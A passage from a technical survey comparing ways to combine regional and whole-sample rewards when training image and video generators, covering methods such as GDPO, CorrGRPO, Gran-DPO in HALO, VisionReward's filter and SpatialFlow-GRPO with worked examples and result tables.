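The conditional reward improved accuracy with both methods but allowed more long answers. With GDPO, accuracy even rose above the untrained model's 55.4%. The conditional reward also made the weights more useful. Lowering the weight of the conditional length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers, whereas lowering the original reward's weight by the same amount had erratic effects.

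Developers could count patch scores only when the whole-sample score is high enough. That would stop a generator from improving the texture of its patches at the expense of the composition. If local faults mattered more, developers could instead count the whole-sample score only when the patch scores are high enough.

But the rule can cause problems when a score has no natural zero. In the maths task, 0 means the answer earned no length reward. HALO's patch scores start at 1 and often lie close together, so replacing one with 0 creates a gap much larger than most real differences in quality. Most of the spread in the regional reward would then come from the condition, and the whole-sample score would in effect count twice. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem in their caption experiments because their language score runs from 0 to 1. They set it to 0, its worst value, when a caption is much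 shorter or longer than the reference.

Applying the condition after standardisation also avoids an arbitrary zero, since 0 then means average. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* does this with a one-sided veto. Let $z$ be the standardised preference score, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds a known fault and 0 otherwise. The adjusted score is

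$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image with a fault and a preference score of +1.4 gets 0, while one with a fault and a score of −0.8 keeps −0.8. An image gets no reward merely for passing the fault detector. The paper's detectors check for garbled text and for photographic realism in images that should have another style.

The veto worked much better than adding the detectors' verdicts as another reward. An automatic judge preferred the trained model to its base model in 63.5% of comparisons with the veto and 52.6% with the added reward. With PickScore as the preference model, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. Training without any detectors did about as well as the veto, at 64.2% (58.1% with PickScore), so the veto avoided the harm done by the added reward but did not improve overall results. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto gave the best results, at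 66.0% (62.6% with PickScore).

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a regional reward, because garbled text is often confined to one part of an image. A detector for extra tails could similarly cancel an otherwise good score for a dog video. But it would cancel the score for the whole clip, which would give the optimiser no information about where the extra tail is.

### Changing only the denominator

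CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the sum of the raw rewards and changes the number that divides it. Their starting point is the variance of a sum. If reward $l$ has standard deviation $\sigma_l$, and $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$, the variance of the total is

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_l R_l\Big) = \sum_l \sigma_l^2 + 2\sum_{l<m} \sigma_l\,\sigma_m\,\rho_{lm}$$

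Ordinary group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. When rewards tend to rise and fall together, this divisor grows and the advantages shrink, which limits the effect of redundant rewards. But the variances and covariances that determine the divisor also depend on the scale of each reward, so a reward on a larger scale can dominate it.

In the paper's example, each of four outputs receives three rewards. The first two rewards are almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.98. The third has a correlation of 0.11 with each of them, but its standard deviation is about nine times as large. Its variance is 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, or 91.1%, so the overlap between the first two rewards barely affects the divisor.

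CorrGRPO removes the standard deviations from the divisor and keeps only the correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l \big(R_{l,i} - \text{mean}(R_l)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}} + \epsilon}$$

Each reward has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the double sum in the example is 3 + 2 × (0.98 + 0.11 + 0.11), or about 5.4. The divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, and all four advantages become about 1.7 times as large.

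The numerator still adds the raw rewards, so in the example the third reward still largely determines which output comes first. Hu and colleagues show that within any group, CorrGRPO's advantages are the ordinary ones multiplied by a single positive number. This changes the group's influence relative to other groups, but not the ranking of its outputs or the direction of its reward-driven update. In the four-clip example, CorrGRPO would therefore keep the order set by the patch scores.

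CorrGRPO's divisor also makes the size of its advantages depend on the units of the rewards. If developers multiplied every reward by ten, ordinary advantages would stay the same, but CorrGRPO's would become ten times as large, because the correlations in its divisor would not change. A team that switched from patch scores of 1–4 to region scores of 0–25 might have to adjust the learning rate.

Despite this, CorrGRPO did better than GDPO in the paper's coding experiments. The models learned from seven rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

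| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO performed about the same as ordinary training except on the largest model. On the benchmark closest to the training data, the largest model solved 55 of 228 problems with CorrGRPO, 37 with GDPO and 36 with ordinary training.

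The choice of rewards may explain part of this. All seven lie between 0 and 1, and Hu and colleagues had weighted them, from 0.05 for correct syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. The raw sum therefore already reflected their priorities, so it makes sense to keep it. Scores from two unrelated reward models, however, may differ in scale arbitrarily. Regional and whole-sample scores often come from different models, so CorrGRPO would leave this difference in place unless developers first rescaled the scores.

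Hu and colleagues also tried their divisor in GDPO's batch-wise step. The average score fell slightly, from 48.88 to 48.21, although the number of problems solved on the benchmark closest to the training data rose from 37 to 39. A small change is roughly what one would expect, because standardising the rewards separately has already removed most of the differences in spread. Their other experiments, on tool use and resistance to malicious instructions, compared CorrGRPO only with ordinary training. As with GDPO, all the tests used language models and whole-sample rewards, so applying CorrGRPO to regional rewards would also be an extrapolation.

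### Running averages and clipping

Rewards of very different sizes were a problem before group-relative training. In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200. DeepMind's early game-playing system, DQN, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so eating a ghost counted the same as eating a pellet.

Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind proposed PopArt in 2016 as an alternative to clipping. Their system contains a value network, which predicts future reward. PopArt keeps running estimates of the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets for these predictions, and trains the network on standardised targets. Whenever the estimates change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the meaning of the network's output would change too. PopArt therefore adjusts the weights $W$ and bias $b$ of the last layer:

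$$W' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,W, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

After conversion back to points, the predictions are exactly the same as before. The network can adapt to new scales without losing what it has learned.

Group-relative training has no value network, so it needs only the running mean and standard deviation. *AdaGRPO* (2026) uses them in image generation to correct a weakness of comparisons within a group. Such comparisons can give a poor image a positive advantage, or a good image a negative one, depending on the other images in the group. The method therefore also compares each image's reward with the running average of past rewards and adds the result to the ordinary advantage. The raw comparison would not average zero within a group, which could destabilise training, so the method adjusts it first.

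Running estimates use many more samples than a single group contains, but they react slowly. If the estimate keeps 99% of its old value at each step, half of that value remains after 69 steps. When the spread of a regional score falls quickly, the divisor stays too large for a while, and the score loses influence. This may be desirable if the remaining differences are mostly noise.

Clipping can be used with standardisation to limit outliers. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* clips the final advantage at ±5 before converting it to DiffusionNFT's range of 0 to 1. An advantage of +1 becomes 0.6, and only advantages at or beyond ±5 reach 0 or 1. A tighter limit would use more of the range but give more samples the same clipped value. Clipping can reduce the influence of a score with a large spread, but it doesn't increase the influence of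 a score with a small one.

### The costs of standardisation

Standardisation can enlarge noise in groups whose samples score almost the same, so several image and video methods use a different divisor:

- *Geo-Align* sets a minimum for each reward's standard deviation.
- *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) finds the group with the largest standard deviation for each reward and uses that number for every group. It reports more stable training as a result.
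- Flow-GRPO's code, according to *CANDOR* (2026), subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, although the usual formula has the group's own.

Suppose a batch contains three groups of equal size, with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30. The table shows the advantage of a sample one standard deviation above its group's mean.

| Divisor | Group with 0.02 | Group with 0.10 | Group with 0.30 |
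|---|---|---|---|
| Own standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Own, but at least 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest in the batch | 0.07 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Whole batch | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1.64 |

The last two options give the first group almost no weight. This helps if the differences within the group are noise, but it also weakens any real ones. The divisor for the whole batch also grows when some prompts are harder than others, because their groups have different means. These differences are irrelevant to comparing samples for one prompt, and developers can remove them by subtracting each group's mean before computing the batch's standard deviation.

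A minimum such as 0.05 has to suit the scale of the reward. It would be far too high for the whole-sample scores in the four-clip example and would hardly matter for patch scores. Dividing by the largest standard deviation needs no minimum, but one group with unusually spread-out scores can shrink the advantages in all the others.

Another option is to leave out groups with little to compare. In *LightningRL*, Hu and colleagues discard a prompt if its answers are too similar in speed or if none is correct. With no correct answers, only speed would distinguish them, and training would reward fast mistakes. A similar rule for regional rewards might skip groups in which every whole-sample score is poor. Generating the discarded samples still takes computing time, which matters more for video than for short text.

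Small groups also give poor estimates of the spread. For normally distributed scores, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 39% of the true value with four samples, 18% with 16 and 15% with 24. GDPO's tool-use experiments used four answers per group, so the balance between the two rewards must have varied considerably from group to group.

The problem is worse when regions appear in only some samples. SpatialFlow-GRPO, for example, standardises rewards across regions that share a label. If only two samples contain a shirt, dividing by the sample standard deviation always gives the shirts advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, whether one is slightly better than the other or far better.

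Standardisation within a group discards the absolute size of the differences. Four patches with scores of 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9 get advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, using the population standard deviation. If the last patch instead contains a mangled hand and scores 1.0, the advantages are exactly the same. The mangled hand gets no larger a penalty than a barely visible flaw, although a regional reward is supposed to make severe local faults count. A divisor computed over the whole batch, or over many past steps, would keep the gap of 2.0 twenty times as large as the gap of 0.1.

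## Combining the two in pairwise training

GDPO and CorrGRPO combine rewards as numbers. Diffusion-DPO learns only which of two samples is better, so a regional reward has to be added as another comparison. Gran-DPO (granular DPO), the training algorithm in HALO, makes ten comparisons for each pair of videos, one between the whole clips and one for each of the nine patches.

### How Gran-DPO works

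Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write 878 prompts, then set 50 aside for validation. The generator made five videos for each prompt. VideoScore scored each video as a whole, and the patch reward model scored its patches. Five videos form ten possible pairs, or 8,280 across the 828 training prompts. Gran-DPO keeps only pairs whose margin is above the median, to leave out pairs that hardly differ. The largest training set in the paper has about 1,200 pairs.

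The video with the higher whole-video score is the winner. With the squared errors from the Diffusion-DPO loss, let

$$S = (E^l_\theta - E^l_{\text{ref}}) - (E^w_\theta - E^w_{\text{ref}})$$

measure how far training has separated the two videos. It starts at zero and grows as the model gets better at denoising the winner, or worse at denoising the loser, than the reference model is. Writing $k$ for $\beta T$, the video loss is the ordinary one:

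$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} = -\log\sigma(k\,S)$$

For patch $p$, let $S_p$ be the same quantity with errors counted only inside that patch. The patch loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\log\sigma(k\,s_p\,S_p)$$

where $s_p$ is $+1$ if the winning video also has the better score in this patch and $-1$ if it has the worse one.

Suppose the clip with the two-tailed dog wins because it is sharper, but the patch with the second tail scores lower than the same patch of the losing clip. The sign for that patch is then $-1$, and its loss trains the generator to denoise the losing clip's patch better and the winner's patch worse. A single pair can therefore train the generator toward the winner in some patches and toward the loser in others. *ToPO* (2026) instead uses the pair's label to set a single direction for the whole pair, and weights determine how much each position counts.

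Gran-DPO adds the ten losses, each with its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{video}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \sum_{p=1}^{9} w_p\,\mathcal{L}_p, \qquad w_p = \min\!\left(1, \frac{M_p}{m_P}\right)$$

Here $M_p$ is the size of the margin between the two patch scores, and $m_P$ is the median patch margin. A comparison with a margin above the median gets a weight of 1, and one with a quarter of the median margin gets 0.25.

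The paper's formula has an extra minus sign in front of the sum. Each loss already contains one, so minimising the printed expression would train the generator towards the losing samples. The extra sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's training curves show implicit rewards rising for winning samples and falling for losing ones, as they would with the sign given here.

### The balance between the ten losses

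Apart from these weights, Gran-DPO has no setting for how much the patches count relative to the whole video. The balance depends on whether training sums the squared errors over all positions or averages them.

At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so $S$ and every $S_p$ are zero and every sigmoid equals 0.5. With all weights at 1, the gradients are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} = -\frac{k}{2}\,\nabla S, \qquad \nabla\sum_p \mathcal{L}_p = -\frac{k}{2}\sum_p s_p\,\nabla S_p$$

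If training sums the errors, $S$ is the sum of the nine $S_p$. When all nine patches agree with the video, the patch losses together produce the same gradient as the video loss, so the two kinds of reward have equal influence. If training averages the errors, $S$ is the mean of the nine $S_p$, and the patch losses together count nine times as much as the video loss.

The difference matters most in patches whose preference contradicts the video's. The table shows the push on a single patch at the start of training. A positive number means a push towards the winning video's version of the patch, and the video loss alone gives a push of 1.

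| Training loss | Patch agrees | Patch contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Video loss only | 1 | 1 |
| All ten losses, summed errors | 2 | 0 |
| All ten losses, averaged errors | 10 | −8 |

With summed errors, the two losses cancel in a contradicting patch, so the generator no longer learns to produce the second tail but doesn't learn to avoid it either. With averaged errors, the patch loss easily overrides the video loss, so the generator learns to avoid the second tail.

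Overriding the video loss is useful only if the patch label is right. The patch model ranks more than a third of random patch pairs in the opposite order from human annotators. With summed errors, a wrong patch label that contradicts the video's label cancels the training signal for that patch. With averaged errors, it trains the patch in the wrong direction with eight times the force of the video loss.

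The balance can shift as training continues. Suppose all nine patches agree and $kS_p$ has reached 0.5 in each. With summed errors, $kS$ is then 4.5, so the video loss has a gradient factor of only 0.011, compared with 0.38 for each patch loss. The gradient from the patch losses is then about 34 times as large as the gradient from the video loss. With averaged errors, $kS$ is also 0.5, and the ratio stays at nine.

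HALO may never have reached that stage. In the paper's plot, the implicit rewards stay within about 0.01 of zero. If those values already include the factor $k$, every sigmoid stayed close to 0.5 and the initial balance held throughout the run.

Huang and colleagues correct for mask size in LocalDPO, and their correction would be a factor of nine for a mask the size of one HALO patch. This works in LocalDPO because each pair has only one regional loss. If nine patch losses were each corrected this way, their sum would outweigh the video loss nine to one unless the developers also divided it by nine.

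### Where scale still matters

The labels, which record which video wins and which sign each patch gets, depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every patch score by 100, or adding five points to each, would leave all the labels the same. A reward with a large spread therefore can't dominate the labels as it would a raw sum.

A reward's scale can affect only the choice of pairs and the weights, and it affects neither if each margin is compared with the median margin for the same type of reward. For example, multiplying all patch scores by 100 also multiplies their median margin by 100, so the ratio $M_p/m_P$ doesn't change.

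The printed weight for the video loss breaks this rule. It divides the video margin by the median *patch* margin:

$$w_{\text{video}} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{M_{\text{video}}}{m_P}\right)$$

Suppose a pair has a video margin of 0.01 and the median patch margin is 0.2. The video loss then gets a weight of 0.05. If 0.01 is a typical margin for this whole-video model, nearly every pair will have a similarly low weight, and the whole-video reward will hardly influence training. With summed errors and full patch weights, the push on a contradicting patch would change from 0 to −0.95. Multiplying the whole-video scores by 20 would restore the weight to 1 without changing the model's judgement of any video.

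The reverse mismatch does less harm. If the whole-video model's margins are much larger than the patch median, clipping holds the weight at 1. This keeps the video loss from becoming too strong, but clear and narrow wins then get the same weight.

The formula may be another misprint, with the median video margin intended. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle the question. But if a pair qualifies for training because its video margin is above the median, dividing that margin by the median always gives more than 1, so the corrected formula would give every pair a clipped weight of 1.

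The consequences for HALO are probably limited because VideoScore and the patch model derived from it have similar scales. Developers who replace either model would need to check the weights, or divide each kind of margin by its own median.

### Results on three generators

Wang and colleagues trained three text-to-video generators with HALO for 8,000 steps each, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. T2V-Turbo-v1 and v2 had already been trained with whole-sample rewards, while CogVideoX-2B had only been pretrained. The table shows five measures from VBench.

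| Measure | T2V-Turbo-v1 | with HALO | T2V-Turbo-v2 | with HALO | CogVideoX-2B | with HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | 72.09 | 72.07 | 72.50 | 69.11 | 60.88 | 61.90 |
| Multiple objects | 51.30 | 54.97 | 59.16 | 67.50 | 68.72 | 72.91 |
| Human action | 95.00 | 95.00 | 96.40 | 97.60 | 97.80 | 98.00 |
| Spatial relationship | 40.35 | 41.10 | 35.58 | 53.19 | 65.23 | 65.24 |
| Scene | 56.35 | 54.72 | 53.60 | 55.07 | 51.09 | 51.16 |
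| Average | 63.02 | 63.57 | 63.45 | 68.49 | 68.74 | 69.84 |

The average for T2V-Turbo-v2 rose by 5.04 points, but the other two generators gained only 0.55 and 1.10. About 70% of T2V-Turbo-v2's gain comes from a single measure, spatial relationship, on which it started unusually low. VideoCrafter2, an older generator in the same comparison, scored 55.29 on that measure without HALO. Scores for showing several requested objects together improved most consistently, rising by 3.7 to 8.3 points on all three generators.

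These gains are surprising for a reward meant to improve local quality. Imaging quality fell by 3.39 points on T2V-Turbo-v2 and hardly changed on v1. None of the five measures directly tests for extra tails or hands. The paper shows a T2V-Turbo-v1 clip of a child with three hands next to a more plausible clip made after training, but this is a selected example.

VideoScore rates videos from 1 to 4 on five aspects. One of them, factual consistency, covers agreement with common sense and is closer to such faults. Its score fell by 0.006 points on T2V-Turbo-v1 and rose by 0.003 on v2 and 0.017 on CogVideoX-2B. The average over all five aspects rose by 0.002, 0.030 and 0.038, respectively.

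Even these small gains are weak evidence of better videos, because VideoScore was also used to choose the winners during training and was the starting point for the patch model. On T2V-Turbo-v2, VideoScore's visual quality score rose from 2.508 to 2.551 after training, while VBench's imaging quality score fell. The two scores don't measure exactly the same things, but when the score used for training rises and an independent one falls, it can be a sign of reward hacking.

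### Removing or replacing parts

Wang and colleagues tested the components on T2V-Turbo-v2, the generator with the large gain.

| Version | VBench average | VideoScore average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.45 | 2.478 |
| Full HALO | 68.49 | 2.507 |
| Without the patch losses | 63.25 | 2.460 |
| Without the video loss | 63.27 | 2.479 |
| Without the weights | 62.86 | 2.489 |
| PickScore as the video model | 64.27 | 2.498 |
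| HPSv2 as the video model | 64.63 | 2.483 |

Used alone, neither the video loss nor the patch losses improved the VBench average, but together they raised it by five points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reward complement each other.

The large gain from combining two parts that don't help separately could be due to chance, because the paper reports only one figure per version and no error margins. A further experiment makes this less likely. The full method reached VBench averages of 65.3, 65.7, 67.2 and 68.5 with 200, 400, 800 and 1,200 training pairs, and even with 200 pairs it did better than any of the altered versions.

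Removing the video loss lowered performance by 5.2 points. It should have made little difference if the patch losses had outweighed the video loss nine to one, or if the video loss had usually had a weight near 0.05. The drop fits summed errors and a substantial video weight better, although a single run can't establish either.

With summed errors, cancellation might explain why the combination worked. Training would then concentrate on patches where both reward models score the same video higher, and two noisy reward models are more reliable when they agree. If each were right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, they would be right 69% of the time when they agreed. But removing the weights should make the cancellation exact, and that version did worst on VBench, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

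Wang and colleagues say that the weights help by directing training towards more challenging samples. But if "challenging" means hard to tell apart, the formula does the opposite, because it gives low weights to pairs with small margins. The weights more likely help by reducing the influence of unreliable labels. Assuming, as in the earlier estimate of their agreement, that the patch model's scores and the annotators' are jointly normal, the two agree on about 70% of patch pairs with margins above the median but on only 55% of those below it, which is barely better than guessing.

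#### Whether PickScore and HPSv2 failed because of scale

The two suggested reasons for the drop with PickScore and HPSv2 are frame-by-frame scoring and a mismatch in scale. *VisionReward* reports how often several reward models chose the same video as people did, excluding ties, and these results cast doubt on the first reason.

| Reward model | GenAI-Bench, clips up to 2 seconds | MonetBench, clips up to 6 seconds |
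|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| PickScore | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 73.0% | 62.5% |

PickScore and HPSv2 ignore the order of frames, yet they matched human judgments more often than VideoScore did on both sets. They could still be less accurate than VideoScore on HALO's videos, but there is no general reason to expect that.

The case for scale also has a problem. Huang and colleagues report average scores between 0.24 and 0.28 for HPSv2 and between 20.8 and 21.7 for PickScore. If HALO used the scores in these units, HPSv2's margins would probably be a few hundredths at most, and the printed weight formula would give the video loss a small weight. Many of PickScore's margins would be large enough to give it full weight. Yet the two versions ended only 0.36 points apart.

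VideoScore and the patch model share an origin, so a third possibility is that they contradict each other less often than the patch model contradicts PickScore or HPSv2. More contradictions would mean more patches where the losses work against each other, and rescaling wouldn't change that.

To test whether scale causes the drop, one could divide the video margins of PickScore and HPSv2 by each model's own median and train again. Scale would be the main cause if the VBench average then rose close to 68.5, and the models' judgements would be the main cause if it stayed near 64. Without this test, the drop shows only that HALO's results depend on which whole-video model it uses.

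### Keeping only pairs without conflicts

Developers can avoid conflicting losses by removing conflicting pairs. *VisionReward* does this for different aspects of quality. Its reward model answers 64 yes/no questions about a video, grouped into nine dimensions such as stability, physics and agreement with the prompt. Each "yes" adds a learned weight to the score for its dimension. The filter keeps a pair only if one video scores at least as high as the other on every dimension:

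$$R_i(\text{dim}_k) \ge R_j(\text{dim}_k) \quad \text{for all } k$$

Training then continues with ordinary DPO. The filter uses only the order within each dimension, so it needs no common scale or mixing weight.

The researchers introduced the filter after finding that Diffusion-DPO shifted some aspects of SDXL's images in unintended ways. To test it, they trained CogVideoX-5B on about 5,000 pairs with and without the filter. Of the pairs chosen by total score alone, 1,456 (28%) contained a conflict. The table shows scores from VisionReward, which they also used to choose the pairs.

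| Dimension | Before training | DPO | DPO with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with prompt | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Motion | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Physics | 0.344 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Preservation of shapes | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| Overall | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

Ordinary DPO improved the total score but made videos follow their prompts less well and reduced their motion. Filtering out pairs with conflicts reversed the loss in prompt-following and cut the decline in motion by about half. The researchers had lowered the minimum lead in total score from 0.8 to 0.6 to get enough pairs without conflicts, so larger margins can't explain the difference.

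Another experiment, on CogVideoX-2B, compared training using VisionReward and the filter with DPO using VideoScore. VisionReward raised the score on VBench's measure for multiple objects from 68.43 to 71.54, while VideoScore left it almost unchanged at 68.66. HALO raised the same generator from 68.72 to 72.91 on this measure. The set-ups differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but a better whole-video reward model with selected pairs achieved much of HALO's improvement without patch scores. The VideoScore result agrees with HALO's ablation, in which the video loss alone brought no gain.

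The same rule, applied to HALO's scores, would keep a pair only if one clip did at least as well as the other overall and in all nine patches. Few pairs would pass. If the ten comparisons were independent and had no ties, the same clip would win all ten in only 0.2% of pairs. If the margins were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between every two, the share would be 18%. Because the patch scores are noisy, many pairs would also drop out because of a scoring error in a single patch.

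A strict filter would also discard some of the most useful pairs. Developers add regional rewards to handle cases like an otherwise better clip with a second tail. The filter would prevent training from rewarding that tail, but the generator would learn nothing from the comparison. A looser rule could discard a pair only when the scores for a patch contradict the whole-sample ranking by a wide margin.

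### Normalising DPO's implicit rewards

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) proposes N-DPO for language models. The method addresses a side effect of DPO in which the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall. Diffusion-DPO has a similar problem, in which the errors on winners and losers rise together. Despite the paper's title, N-DPO doesn't put two rewards on the same scale.

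Im and colleagues illustrate it with three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data rank B above A and don't include C. If training lowers A to 0.12 and B to 0.28, B is then more likely than A, as intended, but C rises to 0.60 even though nobody judged it. DPO doesn't prevent this because its loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards.

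N-DPO therefore adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two answers changes:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bar means that the method takes the $n$-th root of the probability of an $n$-token answer, because long answers otherwise have extremely small probabilities. In the example, B could rise to 0.49 and A fall to 0.21. Their ratio would be the same as before, but they would still add up to 0.7, so C would stay at 0.3 and the penalty would be zero.

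The table compares the two methods on three language models. The length-adjusted win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4. The last two columns show how training changed the average score on seven general benchmarks.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Benchmark change, DPO | Benchmark change, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.80 | −0.98 |
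| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.25 | +3.04 |
| OLMo-7B | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.58 | +0.72 |

N-DPO did better on both measures for all three models. The same penalty had mixed effects on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. It slightly lowered the adjusted win rates of Mistral and Llama but raised OLMo's from 5.2% to 8.7%.

Im and colleagues also tried adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers, similar to the one LocalDPO uses on real videos. This gave Mistral the best benchmark scores but cut Llama's win rate from 18.8% before training to 4.1%. LocalDPO gives its fine-tuning loss a weight of only 0.1, and its video results don't show a comparable drop.

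N-DPO could limit how far the generator drifts on both members of a pair when regional and whole-sample losses are combined. A version for diffusion models might penalise changes in the pair's combined denoising error. HALO's training curves give little sign that it needed such a penalty, since the winners' implicit rewards rose. The penalty also wouldn't correct a video weight of 0.05 or nine patch losses that outweigh the video loss, because it constrains the sum of the pair's probabilities, not the relative size of the losses.

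## Mixing regional and whole-image advantages

In Gran-DPO, patch scores only determine which video wins in each patch and how much that comparison counts. Group-relative training instead turns rewards into advantages, which are numbers that developers can average. SpatialFlow-GRPO, which Yang and colleagues published in June 2026, gives each region of an edited image its own advantage and mixes it with the whole image's advantage. Like SpatialFlow-GRPO, GDPO standardises rewards separately before adding them, but it produces one number per sample rather than one per region.

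### One edit with two targets

The earlier example edit turns a man's shirt red and adds a tree behind him. SFReward's regional rewards combine a region's score $m$ with $q$, the perceptual quality of the whole image. The whole-image reward has the same form, $\sqrt{mq}$ without the constant, but $m$ is the score for the whole edit. In the paper's sample output, this $m$ is 18 and $q$ is 20, so the whole-image reward is $\sqrt{18 \times 20} \approx 19.0$.

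Training generates 12 edits for each instruction, but four are enough to show the calculation. Edit 1 below is the paper's sample, and the other three are invented. All four use $q = 20$.

| | Shirt | Tree | Background | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 20.5 | 19.0 |
| Edit 2 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Edit 3 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| Edit 4 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.4 |

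Yang and colleagues standardise each column separately. Edit 1 has the best whole-image reward (advantage +1.33) but the worst tree (regional advantage −1.62). Flow-GRPO would apply +1.33 to the whole image, including the tree, and so train the editor to produce trees like that one.

If the four edits differed only in the shared $q$, every column would give the same advantages, and mixing them would change nothing.

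### The mixing weight

For region $r$ of edit $i$, the mixed advantage is

$$A^{\text{mix}}_{i,r} = (1-\alpha)\,A^{\text{whole}}_i + \alpha\,A_{i,r}$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is 0 for whole-image training and 1 for purely regional training. The table shows what edit 1 receives in each region.

| Region | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | +1.33 | +1.32 | +1.32 | +1.32 |
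| Tree | +1.33 | +0.59 | −0.14 | −1.62 |
| Background | +1.33 | +1.28 | +1.23 | +1.13 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the editor learns from the good shirt and the intact background, and the tree has almost no effect. Strongly discouraging the tree would require a larger $\alpha$.

Yang and colleagues raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 over the first 500 of 2,000 training steps, following a cosine curve that starts and ends slowly. An edit with these scores would count in favour of its tree until about step 400. They introduce the regional signal gradually because they found that local scores could dominate the updates if they were too strong early on.

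A region keeps the whole-image advantage if its label is rare or its rewards hardly differ. Standardising nearly equal rewards would amplify noise, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that a generator can then learn to exploit quirks of the reward model. They observed this with whole-image scores, which can also be nearly equal, so using the whole-image advantage does not always avoid the problem.

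The fallback also has a drawback. If only one of the 12 edits adds a tree, that edit is exactly the one the editor should learn from, but only the score for the whole image can reward it.

### Large and small regions

The mixing weight balances regional against whole-image judgements. A separate setting balances the regions against each other. If region $r$ covers $|M_r|$ positions in the latent, its share of the loss is

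$$w_r = \frac{|M_r|^{\gamma}}{\sum_j |M_j|^{\gamma}}$$

leaving out a small smoothing term. The paper calls the exponent $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in Diffusion-DPO. In the earlier example of an object that covers 10% of the image, the weights also determine how much a single position counts:

| Exponent $\gamma$ | Object | Background | One object position counts as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
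| 1 | 10% | 90% | 1 background position |
| 0.7 | 18% | 82% | 1.9 background positions |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 9 background positions |

Yang and colleagues set the exponent to 0.7. They think an exponent close to 1 lets a large background dilute the edit, while 0 can give too much influence to small regions with variable scores.

A low exponent also makes the weights depend on how the reward model draws its boxes. If the reward model split the object into two boxes of 5% each, the object's combined weight would rise from 50% to 67% with an exponent of 0, but only from 18% to 21% with 0.7. With an exponent of 1, the weight would stay at 10%.

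Large backgrounds can obscure an edit's effect on the reward even before any weighting. *Region-Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization for Flow-Based Image Editing* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole-image reward as the sum of a part for the edit and a part for preserving everything else, so random changes in the background increase the spread of the total. If the two parts vary independently and equally, the standard deviation of their sum is 1.41 times that of the edit part, and an improvement in the edit produces only 71% of the advantage it otherwise would. The paper's method varies the starting noise almost entirely inside the region to be edited, which keeps the background nearly the same in all the samples. Because this happens before the advantages are calculated, developers could combine it with regional advantages.

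### One policy ratio for each region

The clipping in group-relative training applies to the policy ratio, which is the probability of a denoising step under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. SpatialFlow-GRPO computes one ratio for each region, from the average change in log-probability over the region's positions:

$$s_r = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|M_r|}\sum_{k \in M_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta^{(k)} - \log \pi_{\text{old}}^{(k)}\big]\Big)$$

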